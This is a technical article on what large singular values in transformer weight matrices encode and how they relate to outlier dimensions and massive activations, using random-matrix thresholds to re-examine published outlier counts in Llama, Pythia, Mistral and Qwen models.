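# What the largest singular values of language-model weights encode, and how they relate to outlier dimensions

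## Weight matrices, singular values and the residual stream

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly everything it learns in training is stored in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 226 of them. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with a size called its singular value. In trained models, some pieces are far larger than any in a matrix of random numbers, and researchers who study models through their weights have often assumed that these pieces hold what the model learned.

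When a trained model runs, a few coordinates of its internal state also hold values tens, hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers do not agree on what these coordinates or the large singular values are for. The large singular values might store information about words and the world, or they might support the model's basic internal operations. It is also unclear whether they and the oversized coordinates are two views of the same phenomenon.

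### The residual stream and the matrices that touch it

The model starts by looking up each token in its embedding matrix, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for every item in the vocabulary. The length $d$ is 768 in the small model BERT-base and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which handles each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector $h$ it receives. It computes something from a normalised copy and adds the result:

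$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no computation. Blocks communicate by adding vectors to it and taking projections of it, and whatever one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector in the stream into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

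An attention block has several heads working in parallel (32 in Llama 2 7B), each with its own slice of four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ project the residual stream down to short vectors, with 128 numbers per head in this model. Each head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, which $W_V$ produces, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore determine how much a head attends to each token, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it adds to the residual stream from those tokens. In some newer models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. In Llama 3 8B, 32 query heads share 8 of each, which shrinks $W_K$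 and $W_V$ from 4,096 × 4,096 to 1,024 × 4,096.

The feed-forward block in Llama-style models, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it out, uses three matrices:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big)$$

The up and gate matrices each expand $x$ to three or four times its length. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two expanded vectors entry by entry. The down matrix brings the product back to length $d$. Older models have no gate, only an input matrix and an output matrix with a nonlinearity between them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each hidden unit, or neuron, in the older design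 as matching the residual stream against one pattern and adding one fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the match.

Here, all of these matrices act on column vectors, $x \mapsto Wx$. The query, key, value, up, gate and unembedding matrices therefore have one column for each residual-stream coordinate, and the output, down and embedding matrices have one row for each. In papers that use row vectors, the rows and columns are swapped.

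### Normalisation

Before each block, the model rescales the residual-stream vector. The older recipe, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling did the useful work and dropped the subtraction. Their RMSNorm is

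$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}\; g_j$$

with a learned gain $g_j$ for each coordinate. It matched LayerNorm in their tests, ran 7% to 64% faster, and is what the Llama models use. Leaving the gain aside, it puts every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, whatever length the vector had before.

When one coordinate is very large, RMSNorm shrinks all the others. A vector with 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1, has a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. If one coordinate is 1,000 instead, the root mean square is about 15.7, and RMSNorm reduces that coordinate to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. The next matrix then receives a vector that points almost entirely along one coordinate axis, and whatever the other coordinates encoded is about a sixteenth as strong as before.

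A matrix multiplication immediately follows the gain, so one can fold the gain into that matrix by multiplying each column by its $g_j$, which changes the matrix's singular values. The change may not be small. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a survey of the GPT-2 models by the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that the LayerNorm gains in one block of GPT-2 medium cluster around 0.45, with scattered outliers, most of them close to zero. A gain near zero nearly removes a coordinate from the next block's input.

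### Singular values

For any $m \times n$ matrix $W$, the singular value decomposition is

$$W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, the $u_i$ are too, and the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are never negative. Each term is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind there is. Applied to an input $x$, it gives $s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$: it measures how much of $x$ lies along $v_i$, multiplies by $s_i$, and puts the result out along $u_i$. In the usual shorthand the piece "reads" $v_i$ and "writes" $u_i$.

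A small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$ has singular values $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$, and it is the sum of two pieces, one for each singular value. The larger piece reads the direction (1, 1) and writes along (1, 3). The input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), which comes entirely from the larger piece, and the input (1, −1) gives (3, −1), which comes entirely from the smaller one. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) explains that the largest singular value can also be defined as the most a matrix can lengthen any input, here a factor of 6.71. The squares of the singular values add up to the squares of the entries, 45 + 5 = 50, so the larger piece accounts for 90%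 of that total. It weights both input coordinates equally, although the largest entry, 5, acts on only one of them.

In a query, key, value, up or gate matrix, the reading directions $v_i$ lie in the residual stream and the writing directions lie in a space internal to the block. In an output or down matrix, the writing directions lie in the residual stream and the reading directions in the internal space. It is hard to tell what a piece does from a large $s_i$ without knowing the inputs. If every token has about the same component along $v_i$, the piece writes about the same vector every time and acts as a constant offset. If the component varies with the subject of the text, the piece amplifies a signal related to content.

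### The random edge

Before training, weight matrices are random, so a random matrix is the natural baseline. Fill a large $m \times n$ matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, from a distribution whose extreme values are rare enough. Its singular values then fill an interval with sharp ends, following a curve known as the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the upper end is

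$$s_{\text{edge}} \approx \sigma\,(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$$

For a large $m \times n$ matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the singular values lie almost entirely between $\sigma|\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{n}|$ and $\sigma(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the upper edge for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is 0.01 × (64 + 64) = 1.28, and the largest singular value of a fresh random draw will be very near that. The upper edge for the 1,024 × 4,096 key matrix of a model whose attention heads share keys would be 0.96. A singular value of 5 in either matrix cannot be due to the random draw. For trained matrices $\sigma$ is not known, and papers estimate it in different ways, which changes how many singular values they count as above the edge.

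A spike, a singular value well above this edge, can be invisible in the individual weights. Suppose the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains a rank-one piece with singular value 5, four times the edge, spread evenly over its entries. This piece changes each weight by about 5/4,096, or 0.0012, which is an eighth of the random scatter, and accounts for only 1.5% of the energy. A histogram of the weights would look the same with or without it. Something similar holds in GPT-2, where Conjecture found that the weights in every matrix look close to Gaussian, but the singular values follow a power law, nothing like the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A power-law spectrum also doesn't divide cleanly into a random bulk and a few spikes above it.

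### Semantic content or mechanical structure

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied BERT, Pythia and Llama models and identified the parts of a spectrum outside the Marchenko–Pastur range as areas of feature learning. To check this, they found the directions along which each matrix's inputs vary in real text (the eigenvectors of the activation covariance) and measured the overlap between each reading direction of the matrix and its best-matching eigenvector. In one up matrix of BERT, the overlap rose above 0.5 for singular values outside the range and fell sharply inside it. The best match among 768 random directions would have an overlap of only a little over 0.1. In Pythia's public training checkpoints, there was no overlap at the start and substantial overlap after the first thousand updates.

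That is good evidence that training produced the spikes and that they are related to the data, but not that they are related to meaning. A coordinate that is 1,000 on the first token of every text and about 1 everywhere else would, over texts of 512 tokens, have around 2,000 times the variance of an ordinary coordinate with variance 1. It would dominate any covariance matrix, and a weight matrix that reads it would easily pass the overlap test, even though the coordinate only distinguishes first tokens from later ones.

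Learned structure needs to be separated into semantic and mechanical kinds. Semantic structure distinguishes tokens, facts or concepts by meaning. Mechanical structure serves the model's operation and varies little with meaning. It includes constant offsets, position, overall scale, token frequency, and attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their content. Token frequency is harder to classify because it is a fact about English that any next-token predictor needs, but it counts as mechanical because knowing that "the" is more common than "osmosis" doesn't tell us what either word means. To classify a spike, one can track $v_i \cdot x$ over many tokens and see what it varies with. Some spikes will turn out to be mixtures of the two kinds.

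In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) set every singular value above their estimated edge to zero in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, and its scores on three benchmarks fell close to chance. This shows that the model needs its spikes, but not whether they encode vocabulary or offsets and scales, because losing either would presumably harm the model just as badly.

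The 2021 framework paper's argument implies that single coordinates of the residual stream should not matter, because, normalisation aside, rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model unchanged. Yet real models have extreme coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained small models with random rotations inserted wherever a block reads or writes the stream. The extreme coordinates vanished from the stream and the models performed essentially as well as before, so models can learn structure they don't need. They tentatively attribute the extreme coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special.

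### Kinds of outlier

The literature uses "outlier" for at least five things.

- A spike is a singular value of a weight matrix well above the random edge.
- An entrywise outlier is a single weight far larger than the others in its matrix.
- A band outlier is a whole row or column of a weight matrix with an unusually large norm, tied to one residual-stream coordinate.
- An outlier dimension is a residual-stream coordinate with extreme values on most inputs.
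- A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates on a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter.

Spikes, entrywise outliers and band outliers are properties of the stored weights, while outlier dimensions and massive activations exist only when the model runs on some text. Papers use these terms differently. For example, Sun and colleagues use "spike" for a massive activation, and Dewage and colleagues call a singular value above the edge a spectral outlier. Thresholds are also conventions. Dewage and colleagues flag any weight more than four standard deviations from zero, but a purely Gaussian 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would contain about a thousand such weights, so they rely on repeated bands rather than isolated entries.

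Rotating the residual stream leaves the singular values of every weight matrix unchanged and turns only the directions $u_i$ or $v_i$. It generally removes outlier dimensions, because a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates spreads out to about 16 in each. Band outliers and entrywise outliers disappear in the same way. A spike is therefore never the same object as an outlier dimension, but the vector it reads or writes may lie almost exactly along an outlier dimension's coordinate axis. One can check for this in each matrix by looking for a single dominant entry in $u_1$ or $v_1$.

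## Singular values above the random edge

A singular value is a spike if it exceeds $\sigma(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random part of the entries. In a trained matrix the random and learned parts are added together, so $\sigma$ has to be estimated from their sum. The simplest estimate is the standard deviation of all the entries, but the learned part inflates it and pushes the edge too high. Another estimate is the median singular value, which a few spikes hardly move, divided by the median for a purely random matrix of the same shape with $\sigma = 1$. This works well if that conversion factor is right.

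The choice of method can change the count greatly. Suppose training adds one singular value of 41 and five of 1.5 to the same 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and an edge of 1.28, so that it has six spikes. The largest spike has about as much energy (the sum of the squared entries) as all the noise together. Estimating $\sigma$ from the standard deviation of all the entries therefore gives 0.0142, which raises the edge to 1.81 and leaves a count of one. The median method with the correct factor gives six. With the factor that Dewage and colleagues use, the edge falls to 0.73 and the count is about 1,290.

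A weight matrix with no spikes may still contain learned structure. If training adds a rank-one piece of size $\theta$ to a square $n \times n$ noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, a singular value leaves the bulk only when $\theta$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt n$, which is half the edge. That singular value then sits near $\theta + \sigma^2 n/\theta$. For example, when the edge is at 1.28, a piece of size 1 gives a spike at 1.41, but a piece of size 0.6 leaves the top singular value at the edge.

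### Spikes in BERT, Pythia and Llama

Staats and colleagues decomposed the matrices of BERT-base, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier version of their paper gives the results matrix by matrix, and the NeurIPS 2025 version keeps its main conclusion, that the spectra depart from the random prediction at both ends. They set the edge from the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the entries, because training had strongly shrunk some of the Llama matrices. This choice is conservative for large singular values, so the spikes they report are probably real. But an estimate of $\sigma$ that is too high also raises the lower edge, and some ordinary noise values then fall below it.

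In the tenth block of both Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices have clear spikes, while the attention output matrix stays inside the random range. Averaged over all blocks, the query matrices deviate more from the random curve than the output matrices in all three models. Pythia's up and down matrices have outliers at both ends of the spectrum. In Llama, the up and gate matrices have them, but the down matrix deviates little from the random range. Block 15 of Pythia is an exception to the overall pattern, because the largest singular values of its attention output matrix do align with the data.

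In Pythia, block 20 has many more large singular values than block 2, which Staats and colleagues attribute to weaker gradients in the early layers. The value matrix of block 20 has strong spikes at the end of training, after 143,000 updates, but not at 50,000. In block 10, every type of matrix overlaps with the data by 1,000 updates. The overlap then grows in the query, key and value matrices and fades in the output matrix. This suggests that matrices align with the data before their spikes become large, but doesn't prove it, because the two measurements come from different blocks. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, which follows Pythia models of 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, reports that the distribution of individual weights quickly changes from Gaussian to very heavy-tailed early in training. The formula for the edge assumes that extreme entries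 are rare, so it becomes less reliable as this happens.

It is not settled why training produces isolated spikes. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* describes their origin as poorly understood, and derives the full spectrum only for one attention head trained on synthetic sequences.

To test which singular values matter, Staats and colleagues split the spectrum of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix, and the output matrices were the least sensitive. In the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a group from the middle. A similar experiment on BERT used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before training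 the model on that task made almost no difference to its final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. Below the top of the spectrum, the size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how this can happen.

### Overlap with the data

The main evidence that the spikes are features is the overlap between their reading directions and the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. Staats and colleagues estimated this covariance from two text collections, WikiText and BookCorpus. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the best match expected by chance is about 0.06, so a clear overlap is not due to chance.

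Some overlap, however, is unsurprising. When a matrix computes $Wx$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal at the output, so updates that use this gradient change how $W$ acts along the directions of its inputs. Directions in which the inputs are large or vary a lot get large updates, whatever they represent. Adam's rescaling blurs this effect but should not remove it. We would therefore expect overlap after only 1,000 updates, and it is not evidence of whether the direction encodes a topic or a token's position.

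Massive activations could pass the overlap test too, although normalisation limits how far they can dominate the covariance. In 4,096 dimensions, no normalised coordinate can exceed 64, ignoring the learned gain. If one token in every 512 has a massive activation near this limit, the variance along its coordinate is about $64^2/512 = 8$, while the average direction has a variance of at most 1. If delimiters also have massive activations and make up one token in 20, the variance is about 195. One eigenvector of the covariance may well lie almost entirely along such a coordinate, and a spike that reads this coordinate would then score close to 1. The eigenvector doesn't have to be the leading one, since the overlap measure takes the best match among all of them.

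The covariance subtracts the average input, so it excludes one kind of mechanical structure, a coordinate that is large but has the same value on every token. Position, token frequency and overall scale vary from token to token, so they can still contribute to the covariance.

This explanation roughly predicts that the query, key, value, up and gate matrices should show the most overlap, because they read the residual stream, where massive activations occur. This holds in Llama, where the output and down matrices, which read internal vectors, show little overlap. Pythia's down matrix is an exception. The prediction doesn't distinguish the two interpretations well, though, because features that encode meaning also occur in the residual stream. The test also compares only a matrix's reading directions with its inputs, so it would not reveal whether a spike in an output or down matrix writes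 directly into an outlier dimension.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* gives the mechanical reading some support. It finds that outliers in activations, weights and attention are systematically related, and argues that they arise from the softmax in attention and act as context-dependent scaling factors. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* argues that the alignment of singular vectors with features can be a sound basis for identifying features, and that in many cases a few directions in the weights line up with concepts the model uses. Both papers may be right about different singular vectors. Recomputing the covariance without first tokens and delimiters would help separate the cases, because a spike would lose its overlap if massive activations caused it, and keep it if the cause was something else, possibly token frequency.

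### How noise gets past a low threshold

Dewage and colleagues counted the singular values above the random edge in the attention matrices of 11 models. In Llama 2 7B, query matrices average 1,519 such values, which hold 88% of the energy, and value matrices average 1,392, which hold 79%. Each matrix has 4,096 singular values, so over a third of them would be spikes.

Their threshold explains most of this. With $\gamma$ the ratio of the longer side of the matrix to the shorter, they estimate the noise variance as

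$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{median}(s_i^2)}{1+\gamma}$$

which is really an estimate of $\sigma^2$ times the shorter side. The standard edge for $s^2$ is then $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2\,\hat\sigma^2$. The calculation here assumes that they used this edge, and their smallest value matrices, discussed below, fit the assumption closely.

Dividing by $1+\gamma$ would be right if the median of $s^2$ lay halfway between the two ends of the random range, since in these units the ends are $(\sqrt\gamma-1)^2$ and $(\sqrt\gamma+1)^2$, and their midpoint is $1+\gamma$. It lies well below that. For a square $n \times n$ matrix of noise, write each singular value as $y\,\sigma\sqrt n$. The values of $y$ run from 0 to 2 with density

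$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4-y^2}$$

a quarter of an ellipse. Substituting $y = 2\sin\theta$, the share of singular values below $y$ is $(2\theta + \sin 2\theta)/\pi$. Setting this to one half gives a median of $y = 0.808$, so the median of $y^2$ is 0.653, where the formula assumes 2. The estimated variance is therefore about a third of the true one. The edge for $y^2$ comes out at $4 \times 0.653/2 = 1.306$ when it should be 4, and the edge for $y$ at 1.143 when it should be 2. The share of noise above 1.143 is 31.4%, or about 1,290 of 4,096 singular values. Their share of the energy follows from the same substitution:

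$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\theta-\tfrac14\sin 4\theta\Big) = 71.7\% \quad\text{at } \sin\theta = 0.571$$

So a matrix of pure noise, which has no spikes, would appear in Dewage and colleagues' table with 1,290 outliers holding 72% of its energy. They warn that the estimator is approximate, but they call the discrepancy slight and expect trouble mainly for matrices of unusual shape, although the discrepancy is largest for square ones.

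For a square matrix, the rule simplifies to counting every singular value more than $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times the median, which involves no noise model. The correct multiple is 2.48. Adding real spikes barely changes the count. If 410 of the 4,096 singular values were very large and the rest were noise, the median and the threshold would rise a little, and the count would go from about 1,290 for pure noise to about 1,310. A power law with no random bulk, whose singular values are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, would give about 1,450.

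The counts for square matrices therefore measure how broad the spectrum is. Across all the models, they are 5% to 24% above the noise figure. Query matrices have broader spectra than value matrices of the same size in every model, which agrees with the strong departures from randomness that Staats and colleagues found in query matrices. The two papers seem to contradict each other about output matrices. Staats and colleagues place these inside the random range, while Dewage and colleagues count 1,393 outliers in each one in Llama 2. Subtracting the 1,290 expected from noise removes much of that disagreement. The papers also differ on depth. Dewage and colleagues report energy shares that fall from early to late layers, whereas in Pythia the later block had the larger singular values. But noise alone gives an energy share of 72%, so the share is a weak measure of spikes.

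Two other results in the same paper depend on these counts. In the Mistral-7B experiment, benchmark scores fell close to chance after 112,458 of the model's 327,680 attention singular values (34%) were zeroed, which removed much more than spikes. The paper's totals for single outlying weights also appear to be the spectral counts summed over layers. For Llama 2's query matrices, 1,518.7 × 32 layers is 48,598, and the paper lists 48,599. Its band outliers come from row and column norms, so the edge does not affect them.

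### Key and value matrices with shared heads

In models with grouped-query attention, where query heads share key and value heads, Dewage and colleagues report 6 to 27 times fewer outliers in the value matrices. They conclude that sharing heads leaves the values with little concentrated structure. But sharing heads also changes the matrix from square to 4:1 in Llama 3 8B and to 6:1 or 7:1 in the Qwen2.5 models, and the error in the threshold shrinks as the matrix gets longer.

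For any shape, the random values of $s^2$ in the same units have density

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(b-\lambda)(\lambda-a)}}{2\pi\lambda}, \qquad a,b = (\sqrt\gamma \mp 1)^2$$

At 4:1, the range is 1 to 9 and the median is 3.66. Dividing the median by 5 gives an estimated variance of 0.73 instead of the true value of 1, which puts the edge at 6.6 instead of 9. At 7:1, the median is 6.67 and the divisor is 8, so the estimated edge is 11.1 instead of 13.3. Integrating the density above each estimated edge gives the share of noise values that the rule would count as signal.

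| Shape | Correct edge, as a multiple of the median singular value | Edge under the rule | Noise counted | Energy of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.48 | 1.41 | 31.4% | 72% |
| 4:1 | 1.57 | 1.34 | 13.4% | 25% |
| 6:1 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 10.0% | 18% |
| 7:1 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 8.9% | 15% |

These shares turn into counts that one can set beside the published ones.

| Matrix | Size | Count from noise alone | Count reported | Energy from noise alone | Energy reported |
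|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,392 | 72% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 219 | 25% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 341 | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B value | 512 × 3,584 | 46 | 73 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1,536 | 26 | 27 | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 11 | 13 | 15% | 16% |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the reported count for value matrices falls by a factor of 6.4. Noise alone would make it fall by a factor of 9.4, because the matrix has fewer singular values and the threshold is less inaccurate. The count exceeds the noise figure by 59% in Llama 3, compared with 8% in Llama 2. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since a square matrix can never have more than half of its singular values above 1.41 times the median and so has little room to show an excess. Still, the data don't support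 the claim that sharing heads removed structure from the values in Llama 3.

In the two small Qwen models, by contrast, the value matrices have almost exactly the counts and energy shares of pure noise. This match is also the best evidence that Dewage and colleagues used the standard edge. The matrices may still have a few spikes, since at these shapes each real spike raises the count by only about a half, and an average over layers could hide one layer that has several. It is impossible to tell from these models whether Qwen's value matrices would look the same without shared heads, because none of the models has an otherwise identical counterpart trained without them.

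Shape doesn't affect the comparison between keys and values, because the two matrices are the same size in each of these models. Llama 3's keys have 341 singular values above the random edge and its values have 219. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the keys have 44 and the values 13. Keys have more in every model for which the paper lists both, though the gap is small in models without shared heads. So the spectra of the key matrices, which help decide where a head attends, depart further from randomness than those of the value matrices, which determine what it copies.

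## Large single weights and large singular values

One can look for unusual structure in a weight matrix among the individual weights or among the singular values, and the two searches can disagree about the same matrix. One relation between them always holds. An input with a 1 in coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere comes out as column $j$, and no input grows by more than a factor of $s_1$, the largest singular value. A column is at least as long as its largest entry, so

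$$\max_{ij}|W_{ij}| \;\le\; \text{length of the longest column} \;\le\; s_1$$

A matrix with a huge weight must have a huge singular value, but many small weights can also produce one. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries are all 0.05 has a singular value of about 205.

### Four patterns in one noise matrix

Real matrices also contain noise, which hides some patterns from each search. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the singular values stop at the random edge, 128. The largest weight is about 5.4 in size, and about 1,060 of the 16.8 million weights lie more than 4 standard deviations from zero. If we add a rank-one piece with singular value $\theta$ to this noise, the earlier rule gives a spike at $\theta + 4096/\theta$ when $\theta$ exceeds 64, and none otherwise.

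Suppose one weight is 100. Its strength is 100 and the spike is at 100 + 41 = 141. The weight is easy to find by looking at the largest weight, but it adds only one to the number of weights beyond 4 standard deviations. A weight of 50, about nine times the size of the largest noise weight, would also be obvious but would leave the top singular value at 128.

Suppose instead that one column has a standard deviation of 3. Its length is 192, compared with about 64 for ordinary columns. Noise accounts for 1 of the column's variance of 9, so the added part has strength $\sqrt 8 \times 64 = 181$, and the singular-value spike is at 204. About 750 of the column's weights are larger in magnitude than 4 ordinary standard deviations, but none is much larger than 11. Ordinary columns have about one weight beyond 4 standard deviations for every four columns.

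The third pattern is a diffuse rank-one piece of strength 200, the product of two vectors whose entries are all the same size with random signs. It raises or lowers each weight by 200/4,096, or 0.049. Its spike is at 220, higher than those from the single large weight or the wide column, but checks on individual weights will not detect it.

The last pattern adds an offset of 0.05 to every weight. This offset is also a rank-one piece, with strength 0.05 × 4,096 = 205, and its spike is at 225. The individual weights again look normal, but their average does not. The average of 16.8 million noise weights has a standard error of about 0.0002, so an average of 0.05 is 205 standard errors from zero.

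Randomly permuting all the weights distinguishes the diffuse pattern from the offset, which are otherwise nearly alike. The permutation removes the diffuse pattern, which depends on how the signs are arranged, but preserves the offset because it is the same on every weight.

| Planted pattern | Largest weight | Weights beyond 4 s.d. | Largest singular value | Largest singular value after shuffling |
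|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1,060 | 128 | 128 |
| One weight of 100 | 100 | 1,060 | 141 | 141 |
| One column with s.d. 3 | 11 | 1,790 | 204 | 128 |
| Diffuse piece of strength 200 | 5.4 | 1,060 | 220 | 128 |
| Offset of 0.05 | 5.4 | 1,090 | 225 | 225 |

The counts in the third column vary by about 33 between random draws, so the offset's count of 1,090 can't be distinguished from chance. None of the four patterns accounts for more than 0.25% of the matrix's energy.

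The singular vectors help distinguish the patterns. In a square matrix of this kind, the share of the top singular vector's squared length along the planted direction is $1 - 4096/\theta^2$. For the wide column this is 87.5%, so the reading direction $v_1$ has one entry of about 0.94 at that column's position. In a query matrix, such a spike would read a single residual-stream coordinate. For the single weight the share is 59%, and both $u_1$ and $v_1$ have one entry of about 0.77. For the diffuse piece and the offset the share is about 90%, but the planted direction is spread over all 4,096 coordinates, so neither spike is related to an outlier dimension.

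The offset multiplies the sum of the input's coordinates, which LayerNorm sets to zero unless its learned gains and biases make it nonzero again. The largest spike may therefore have almost no effect in a matrix whose input comes from LayerNorm, but the same spike could have an effect in a Llama-style model, which uses RMSNorm.

In an $n \times n$ matrix, a single weight produces a spike if it exceeds $\sqrt n$ standard deviations, while an offset shared by all the weights needs to exceed only $1/\sqrt n$ of a standard deviation. These thresholds are 14 and 0.07 at a width of 200, and 64 and 0.016 at 4,096. As networks get wider, spikes are therefore less likely to come from single weights and more likely to come from tiny offsets.

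### Counting large weights in attention matrices

Dewage and colleagues' table of flagged weights, those more than 4 standard deviations from zero, seems to repeat the singular-value counts. Besides the Llama 2 query total, two other matches suggest this. The table's four entries for Mistral-7B add up to 112,471, almost the same as the 112,458 singular values zeroed in that model. For the value matrices of Llama 3 8B, the table lists 7,012 weights, and an ablation zeroed 7,013 to match the number of outlying singular values.

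Dewage and colleagues also zeroed the flagged weights in Llama 3 8B and reported their counts with the ablation results. A Gaussian matrix has about 63 such weights per million.

| Llama 3 8B, all 32 layers | Flagged weights in the table | Weights zeroed in the ablation | Expected from a Gaussian | Ratio of zeroed to expected | MMLU score after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 49,133 | 883,337 | 34,000 | 26 | 0.488 |
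| Key | 10,921 | 234,239 | 8,500 | 28 | 0.442 |
| Value | 7,012 | 98,866 | 8,500 | 12 | 0.612 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, on which the intact model scores 0.660 and guessing scores 0.25.

By these counts, large weights are slightly more common per entry in the key matrix (0.175%) than in the query matrix (0.165%). Dewage and colleagues conclude from the table that query and output matrices hold roughly 85% to 93% of the large weights in models with shared key and value heads, but the query matrix has four times as many entries as the key matrix. The value matrices have 12 times as many large weights as Gaussian noise would, although they seemed to have almost none.

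A count of this kind does not show how the large weights are arranged. The observed number would result if about 40 of the 4,096 columns in each query matrix had a standard deviation of 3, or if the whole matrix followed a distribution with heavier tails. A Laplace distribution, for example, puts 0.35% of its values beyond 4 standard deviations, about twice the share in the query matrices. The heatmaps in the paper suggest bands. The query matrices have row bands, which Dewage and colleagues link to particular attention heads rather than to residual-stream coordinates. The output matrices have column bands, which they interpret as preferred output dimensions. By the shapes they give, however, each column of the output matrix belongs to a head, and the rows are the residual-stream dimensions. Unless the heatmaps are transposed, both sets of bands show that some heads have larger weights than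 others.

In the ablations, zeroing 0.17% of the key weights lowered the MMLU score by 22 points. But each of these weights is at least 4 standard deviations in size, so together they hold at least 2.8% of the energy, and the paper does not test removing the same energy in some other way.

Zeroing large weights doesn't remove the spikes either. In the wide-column example, zeroing everything beyond 4 standard deviations leaves the column with a standard deviation of about 1.85 and moves the spike from 204 to 141, which is still above the edge. It doesn't affect the diffuse piece or the offset. In the single-weight example, zeroing the top singular value reduces the weight from 100 to about 17, still three times the size of any noise weight. Ablating large weights therefore tests something different from ablating large singular values, even in a matrix where both have the same cause.

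Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their entry analysis lacks shuffled and randomly initialised controls. Shuffling the weights would preserve the number of large ones but break up any bands, so comparing the original and shuffled heatmaps would show how much of the pattern is not due to chance.

### The shuffling test

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool by Charles Martin, shuffles weight matrices to look for spikes that remain after the shuffle. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) named these spikes correlation traps. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes the test in five steps.

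1. Take one weight matrix from a saved copy of the model.
2. Shuffle its entries. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, spells this out: flatten the matrix into a list, permute the whole list at random, and fill a matrix of the same shape with the result.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, square them and divide by the number of rows, which gives the eigenvalues of $\frac1N W^\top W$.
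4. Fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the bulk of these eigenvalues. The fit estimates the variance of the noise.
5. Count every eigenvalue that lies beyond the fitted upper edge by more than the usual chance variation of the largest eigenvalue. Each one is a trap.

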